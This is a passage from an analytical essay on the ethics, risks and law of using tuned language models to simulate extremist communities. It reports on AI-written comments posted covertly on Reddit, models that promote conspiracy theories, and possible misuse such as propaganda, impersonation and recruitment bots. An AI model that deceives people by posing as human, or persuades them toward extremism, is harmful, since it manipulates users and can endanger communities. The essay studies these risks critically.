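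The keto and diet community could suffer, because the study's tuned models put it in the same high-risk category as the pro-eating-disorder community. Chu and colleagues call this a concerning sign that it may be a gateway to eating disorders. That result is unchecked, but even if one keto dieter in ten had an eating disorder, restricting the whole community would affect nine people without an eating disorder for every person with one. Chu and colleagues argue that scoring communities protects privacy better than diagnosing individuals, but this stops being true once a platform acts on the score, because bans fall on individuals. They recommend that human moderators review the models' decisions.

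They add that any approximation of a community leaves out its minority members. The survey audit by Wang and colleagues suggests that the errors can be severe for religious and ethnic minorities. In six of its eleven main models, simulated Americans of Mexican origin were less likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, whereas among real respondents they were more likely to. Almost half of the clear differences the models produced between ethnic groups in that survey were in the wrong direction.

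People in these groups also face a greater privacy risk, because a researcher who wants to compare religions or ethnic groups has to give the model some of the members' most sensitive data. In one of the two surveys, four demographic facts and the eight earlier answers in the prompt were enough to single out 90% of respondents. Synthetic people can't be relied on to reveal unfair treatment either. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that a team could use them to check a system for bias and wrongly certify it as fair.

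Attributing violent beliefs to a group may also make other people more hostile to it. Obaidi, Bergh and Dovidio (2025), in *Reciprocal escalation of violent extremism*, gave some non-Muslim Danes a text saying that Muslims in Scandinavia endorsed violence against the West. The text summarized real research but deliberately exaggerated it in the style of right-wing media. Those who read it reported stronger intentions to use violence in defense of non-Muslims than a control group that read about wearing glasses while driving. Months later, a second text described how Muslims had reacted to the non-Muslims' hostility, and the gap between the two groups widened.

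Most participants still strongly opposed violence, and 56% dropped out before the second round. The results were less clear among Muslims who read about non-Muslims' hostility. The experiment also lacked a group that read an accurate summary, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the exaggeration. With that group added, the experiment would be a good test of the harm an exaggerated simulation could do.

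Evidence is mixed on whether correcting false beliefs about a group reduces hostility toward it. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes research in which Jews and Arabs each underestimated the other side's opposition to violence, and seeing accurate figures strengthened their own opposition. But *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* reviewed 67 statistical tests and found only weak evidence that corrections work. In its own experiments with 2,846 people, changing Americans' beliefs about the other party had no consistent effect on hostility or support for violence. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) found that corrections have no effect when people also see competing information. An agency that publishes an exaggerated picture of a community therefore can't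 count on a correction to undo the damage.

### Why fluent text earns trust

When a simulated member explains in three vivid paragraphs why he supports violence, readers can't tell how many real members would agree with him. A table that puts support for violence at 12%, plus or minus 9 points, would show them how uncertain the estimate is.

Experiments with ordinary questions suggest that people trust a model's simulations more than they should. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Confidence fell when the explanation included a phrase such as "I am not sure". In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong,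 participants who saw an explanation gave the correct answer 17.2% of the time, less often than those who didn't see one.

Research on news stories offers a closer comparison between a character and a table of figures. Gaskins, Barabas and Jerit (2020), in *Qualitative Quotes*, found that quotations from individual poll respondents influenced readers' policy views at least as much as the poll's overall figures. They also describe a 1996 experiment in which a news story reported that 30% of family farms lost money each year. Readers overestimated the share when most of the farmers quoted were failing, even though the story gave the correct figure. They were more accurate when the quotations matched the true proportions. Presenting simulated members in realistic proportions might help in the same way, but this requires data that extremist communities rarely provide. However, *Vox pops vs. poll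 results* reports that newer studies and meta-analyses give a more complex picture of how quotations compare with polls.

Experts can also be impressed by an inaccurate simulation, at least at first. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), 19 researchers who interview people for a living questioned GPT-4 Turbo as it played the kind of people they studied. One of them (pseudonym Cameron) found the answers so detailed that she considered using the method in her own work. She first had the model play a low-income Latina student admitted to an Ivy League university. When she then gave it no demographic details, it played a well-prepared student with ample resources and a supportive family. She noticed only after comparing the two that the model had described the Latina student's community mainly by what it lacked. Cameron had interviewed real students and could recognize the stereotype, but many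 analysts have never spoken to a member of the extremist group they study.

Polished simulations aren't always trusted more. *ConSearcher* (2026) tested a tool that answers questions through simulated members of an online community, and some participants found the heavily personalized details distracting and preferred real people. Researchers could test the effect of polish directly by giving two groups of analysts the same inaccurate simulation results, one as interviews and the other as a table with margins of error, and comparing how willing each group is to act on them.

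### Are analysts' own guesses any better?

A defender of simulation can reply that the alternative is often guesswork, which is also inaccurate. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* cites a survey in which people guessed that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when the true figure was 6%, and that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when the true figure was 2.2%. Politicians also have false beliefs about their opponents. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support* (2023) found that correcting these beliefs made legislators less supportive of undemocratic practices. If people are this wrong about a major party, their guesses about a closed jihadist channel may be worse. However, none of these people were professional analysts of extremism.

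One argument for preferring a crude method to expert intuition is Robyn Dawes's 1979 finding that simple rules, applied consistently to a few facts, tend to beat people's overall judgment. Suchecki and Florès cite this finding and observe that synthetic respondents behave much like such rules. But the finding also supports using an actual simple rule, which is cheaper and easier to check. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) accordingly examines whether synthetic users predict people's answers better than a naive estimate based on demographics. A simulation of extremists should have to predict better than both the analysts and a simple estimate.

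A fair comparison would use questions whose answers become known later, such as what share of a forum's active members will appear on a particular rival site within a month of a ban. Researchers would randomly assign analysts to work alone, with a simulation, or with a one-page table of figures from earlier bans. Each analyst would give an estimate and a range, and recommend an action. The researchers would score the estimates, check how often the ranges contained the true answer, and add up the wrongful and missed interventions using weights chosen in advance. If analysts with the simulation did better than those working alone but worse than those with the table, the agency should use the table.

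The comparison should also score each team's average estimate, because a simulation can make that average less accurate even when it improves the individual analysts' estimates. Suppose ten analysts working alone are each typically off by 20 points, in random directions. Their average will typically be off by only about 6 points, because many of their errors cancel out. If all ten instead adopt the estimate of a simulation that is 15 points too high, each will typically be closer to the truth, but their average will be 15 points too high. Working alone would help less if the analysts shared the same stereotypes, and the experiment would show the extent of those shared stereotypes.

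## Should researchers build these models, and under what conditions?

A simulation of extremists could be worth building if it kept people out of danger or let researchers study groups they can't study in other ways. But others could misuse it, it uses people's words without their consent, and older methods may work better. Researchers also have to decide separately whether to build a model, whether to release it, and whether to let it interact with real people.

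### What a simulation could spare people

Questioning a simulated member of a violent group avoids the danger a researcher can face when interviewing a real one. But researchers can't tell whether the simulated answers are right without some data from real members. A simulation might therefore reduce the number of risky interviews, for example by helping researchers find confusing questions in advance, but it can't replace them all. Interviews with former members are also usually safer than interviews with current ones, and they record what real people remember thinking.

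Moderators and activists have to read a lot of abuse. Rogers, in *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech*, reports that people who reply to hateful posts can become targets, and that some feel overwhelmed. These people have suggested that AI could keep them anonymous and reduce how much harmful material they must review. This is a good argument for automation, but not necessarily for simulating extremists. A detector or a drafting tool can spare staff without imitating anyone. A simulation produces more hateful text, and someone has to read a sample of it to check the quality.

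Some groups refuse to take part in research or give guarded answers. Chu and colleagues point out that stigma can bias survey answers about mental health. An accurate simulation of such a group reveals what members chose not to tell researchers, and an inaccurate one attributes to them views they don't hold. Revealing what members withheld is less serious if the results describe only the group as a whole. The public also has a strong interest in knowing how many members of a group support violence, whether or not they want to answer, but a much weaker claim to know the private opinions of people who believe in UFOs.

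There is little evidence that simulated extremists help moderators or prevention workers. This justifies small trials rather than a ban on the research, because only trials can provide better evidence. Each trial should compare the simulation with the simplest alternative, such as a detector trained on real posts or a scripted training exercise. If the alternative works as well, there is no reason to accept the risks of simulating extremists.

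### Would extremists gain from one more release?

Extremists can already download capable models and tune them, so a defender can argue that one more model makes no difference. The expected harm that a release adds is roughly

p × (H₁ − H₀)

where p is the probability that someone misuses the model, H₁ is the harm that person would do with it, and H₀ is the harm the same person would do with tools that are already public. The defender's argument works only if H₁ and H₀ are nearly equal.

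People who would misuse such a model will often be able to build their own. Chu and colleagues needed only about three hours on four powerful chips to tune a model on one community. CREST's guide, republished in 2023, described such tuning as difficult but predicted that it would soon become easy. The guide also explains that a tuned model can be more useful than a general one because extremists quickly spot text that gets their group's language wrong. The people who gain most from a ready-made model may therefore be outsiders who want to impersonate the group.

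The same argument weakens the case for releasing the model. If anyone can make an equivalent in an afternoon, other researchers can too, so they lose little if the first team keeps its copy private. They couldn't check the original results exactly themselves, but the team could run their tests for them without handing over the model. A model that is hard to recreate, perhaps because it was trained on private chats, would be more useful to other researchers but also more dangerous if it leaked. The existence of open models is therefore not a good reason to publish either kind.

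### When fidelity makes a model more dangerous

Chu and colleagues wanted their models to reproduce the harm in each community's posts as well as its style. Success at this makes a model both more useful and more dangerous. How far the same applies to other models depends on what they reproduce.

| What the model reproduces | Possible use | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Training detectors | Writing propaganda |
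| Range of attitudes | Planning surveys and prevention programs | Little |
| Collective behavior | Testing a ban | Planning how to survive a ban |
| Reactions to messages | Testing counter-messages | Testing recruitment messages |

The overlap is greatest in the last row. A model that correctly predicted which message would persuade a doubter to leave could also predict which one would persuade him to stay. For language, a team can keep most of the benefit and reduce the danger by training a detector with the model and sharing only the detector.

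However, low fidelity doesn't make a chatbot safe, as the Windsor Castle case suggests. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Both safeguards would make a simulated recruiter less faithful, since real recruiters lie and willingly promote their cause.

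### Consent and ethics review

Forum members rarely agree to let anyone train a model on their posts. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes how using posts without permission can cause problems even when no model is involved. In 2024, a British team published a paper based on anonymized posts from a Reddit forum about schizophrenia. The team hadn't asked for the moderators' approval, which the forum's rules required. After extensive complaints, the researchers apologized and retracted the paper.

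Some people think the retraction went too far, because reading public posts isn't an experiment on the people who wrote them. That argument is stronger for a study that counts themes in posts than for a model tuned on them, which can repeat posts word for word and attribute views to members on subjects they never discussed.

Asking for permission makes more sense with some communities than with others. The moderators of a forum about an illness can reasonably speak for its members, but a terrorist group's leaders shouldn't be able to veto research on their propaganda. Still, an extremist forum may have members who are children or merely curious. A team that goes ahead without consent should remove names and private details, and ask someone outside the project, perhaps a former member, whether the use is fair.

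Ethics committees may never consider these questions. Corso and colleagues state that their conspiracy study falls outside human-subject review because it had no participants. Their study probably endangered nobody, but the same reasoning would exempt a team that trained a model to recruit for a neo-Nazi group, because the people the model might harm would encounter it only after the study ended. In a 2021 review that Retraction Watch cites, only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar, though others may have had an ethics review without mentioning it.

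The University of Edinburgh's *Counter terrorism and security* rules strongly advise anyone who plans to access or store extremist material to get ethics approval first and to use the university's secure storage. This advice applies whether or not a study has participants. Universities could extend it to models and have ethics committees ask who might use a model later and what they could do with it.

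### What two research teams held back

Chu and colleagues foresaw that someone could use their method to produce harmful text. In their ethics statement, they promise to share the code only with researchers who have legitimate purposes, and the generated tweets only after a detailed inquiry. But in a footnote on the first page, they offer both data and code on GitHub, so readers can't tell which policy applies. Restricting the code would achieve little anyway, because they explain the method in the paper and the tuning is routine.

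The members' tweets needed more protection. The team anonymized them before training, but the paper's first figure includes one from the pro-eating-disorder community, apparently word for word. Anyone could search for that sentence and might find the person who wrote it. The figure could have used a paraphrase just as well.

Corso and colleagues shared no model outputs outside the research and reported their results only in general terms. But they printed example prompts and used published questions and freely available models, so a reader could regenerate similar answers fairly easily. Publishing the original outputs would have added little danger and would have helped other researchers investigate odd results, such as the conspiracy personas' high scores for open-mindedness.

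Both teams restricted things that others could easily recreate. A better policy would be to protect the members' original posts and any model tuned on them, and to publish the method, the test scores and a small sample of outputs checked for private details.

### Secret posting among real people

Even a team with good reasons to build a model may have no right to let it pose as a person. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. For each comment, models wrote 16 candidates and another model chose which one the team would post. To personalize some comments, a model first guessed the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers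 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt for this step, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The accounts invented personal histories, though they didn't imitate an extremist community. One posed as a rape victim, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some identity for the writer. The analysis was exempt from ethics review because the posts weren't by humans and contained no identifying information. The exemption is another example of the gap, since the comments were replies to real people.

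Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers defended the study by saying that they had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. But they approved comments containing invented traumas, so they can't have counted the deception itself as a harm.

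The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in advance. According to 404 Media, it called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. This advice wasn't binding. The principal investigator later received a formal warning, although the university had first told the moderators that the risks were minimal. Reddit announced legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish, and the committee said it would adopt a stricter process. Requiring committees to review more projects won't be enough if researchers can ignore their advice.

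Researchers can learn much of what the Zurich team wanted to know without posting secretly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including world championship debaters, in experiments with 6,923 people. The AI was reliably more persuasive. Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. He gave some of his 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, the chatbot had shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

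Kalla's participants used a chatbot, so his result doesn't show how persuasive AI is when it poses as a fellow forum member. Researchers could study that on a forum built for the purpose, with volunteers who know that some members may be machines. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias likewise condemn the Zurich experiment in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but they defend research that is open about what it does.

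CREST's guide suggests a more aggressive kind of secret posting, in which people who want to disrupt extremist forums could use tuned models to troll them more cheaply and credibly, so that fewer people visit. The guide gives no evidence that this would work. To be credible, the bots might have to write extremist posts, which visitors might believe. Police could waste time on invented threats, and fake posts would spoil the archives that researchers need to check simulations. Committed members might move to a private channel.

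The guide also suggests bots that spread deradicalizing messages. These would add no extremist posts, but they would still deceive people if they posed as human. Rogers reports that people trust counter-speech less when they know AI wrote it, but labeling the bots is still worthwhile. If members of a conspiracy forum discovered a secret campaign, it would confirm their suspicion that outsiders were manipulating them.

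### The law in Britain and the EU

British law treats researchers who hold terrorist material more leniently than those who spread it. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offense to collect, possess or view online any information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing terrorism, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Bomb-making instructions clearly qualify, while most slogans and boasts probably would not. Anyone who can prove a reasonable excuse has a defense, and the Act expressly includes academic research as a reasonable excuse.

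The Terrorism Act 2006 has no research defense for its offenses of encouraging terrorism and disseminating terrorist publications. The second offense covers distributing such a publication, sending it electronically, or possessing it with a view to doing either. The person must intend to encourage or assist terrorism, or be reckless about doing so, but the offense doesn't require anyone to have acted on the material. Courts must also consider the circumstances. A researcher who sends jihadist posts to a vetted colleague to test a detector is therefore in a much stronger position than one who puts them online for anyone to download.

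The 2006 Act protects people who can show that the material neither expressed their views nor had their endorsement, and that this was clear at the time. The defense isn't available to someone who intended to encourage terrorism. For the offense of disseminating publications, it also doesn't cover practical material such as attack instructions. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Explanation of offence* (2026) notes that the defense to encouragement has not arisen in any reported case. Someone running a secret troll bot that praised terrorism would have trouble using the defense, because the bot works only if readers believe the praise is sincere.

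How these offenses apply to a model is less clear. The 2006 Act defines a publication as an article or record containing something to read, hear or watch, but a model is a file of numbers that produces text only when someone runs it. According to the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*, the Independent Reviewer, Jonathan Hall, has also pointed out that only human beings can commit terrorism offenses. That makes it hard to decide who is responsible for a chatbot's words.

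Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, calls chatbot radicalization the most difficult AI problem he considered and recommends considering a new offense based on race hatred. According to John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*, he suggested banning the creation or possession of computer programs designed to stir up such hatred. A broadly worded ban could also cover a research model of a neo-Nazi forum, so it would need a research defense as explicit as the one in section 58.

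The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online requires platforms to remove such content within an hour of an official order. It exempts material published for research, education, journalism or art, or to counter terrorism. The exemption depends on the true purpose of publication, so calling a propaganda archive "research" doesn't by itself exempt it.

The EU's AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which could cover a model that stays in the laboratory but probably not a chatbot for the public. Providers of public chatbots must generally make sure people know they are talking to a machine. As Jaidka and Ahmed note, the Act also prohibits purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behavior and impair informed decisions. That ban applies only if the techniques cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, and a chatbot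 that convincingly plays an extremist recruiter could well meet that condition.

### Two projects

Suppose a British university team wants to build a detector for jihadist recruitment posts. It has 3,000 real posts and wants a tuned model to write 20,000 more, all for use on its own computers. The team should go ahead if it meets five conditions.

1. *Test.* It trains one detector on the real posts, one on the synthetic posts and one on both, then tests all three on newer real posts. If the synthetic posts don't help, it deletes them.
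2. *Material.* It removes attack instructions, names and private details before training. The academic-research defense may cover instructions that slip through, but the detector doesn't need them.
3. *Review.* It gets ethics approval even though the study has no participants, and it agrees in advance to follow the committee's advice.
4. *Storage.* It keeps the posts and the tuned model on a secure system, records who uses them and sets a date for deleting them.
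5. *Release.* It publishes the method and test scores, and lets platforms use the detector through a controlled service. If anyone could download the detector, a propagandist could keep rewriting a post until it passed.

The benefit is uncertain, but the team can measure it. A leak would do limited damage if the posts resemble ones the group already publishes.

In the second project, a charity wants to put a chatbot online that speaks as a recruiter, so that parents and teenagers can learn to recognize recruiters' methods. The charity should not launch it. If 100,000 people used it and it drew one in 20,000 toward the group, it would have helped to recruit five people, and the charity might never find out. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people trusted AI more after talking to the model that promoted a theory than after talking to the one that debunked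 it. Later corrections reversed the effect on belief, but the charity couldn't make visitors to a public website stay for one.

A prominent warning would help show that the charity doesn't endorse the recruiter's views, but it wouldn't control what the chatbot says. Hall has warned that some chatbots presented as fun or satire will promote terrorism when given the right prompts. A fixed script, written with former extremists, could teach the same warning signs without generating a new argument for each lonely visitor. If the charity believes free conversation teaches more, it could compare the two with adult volunteers in a supervised class, where an instructor talks to everyone afterwards.
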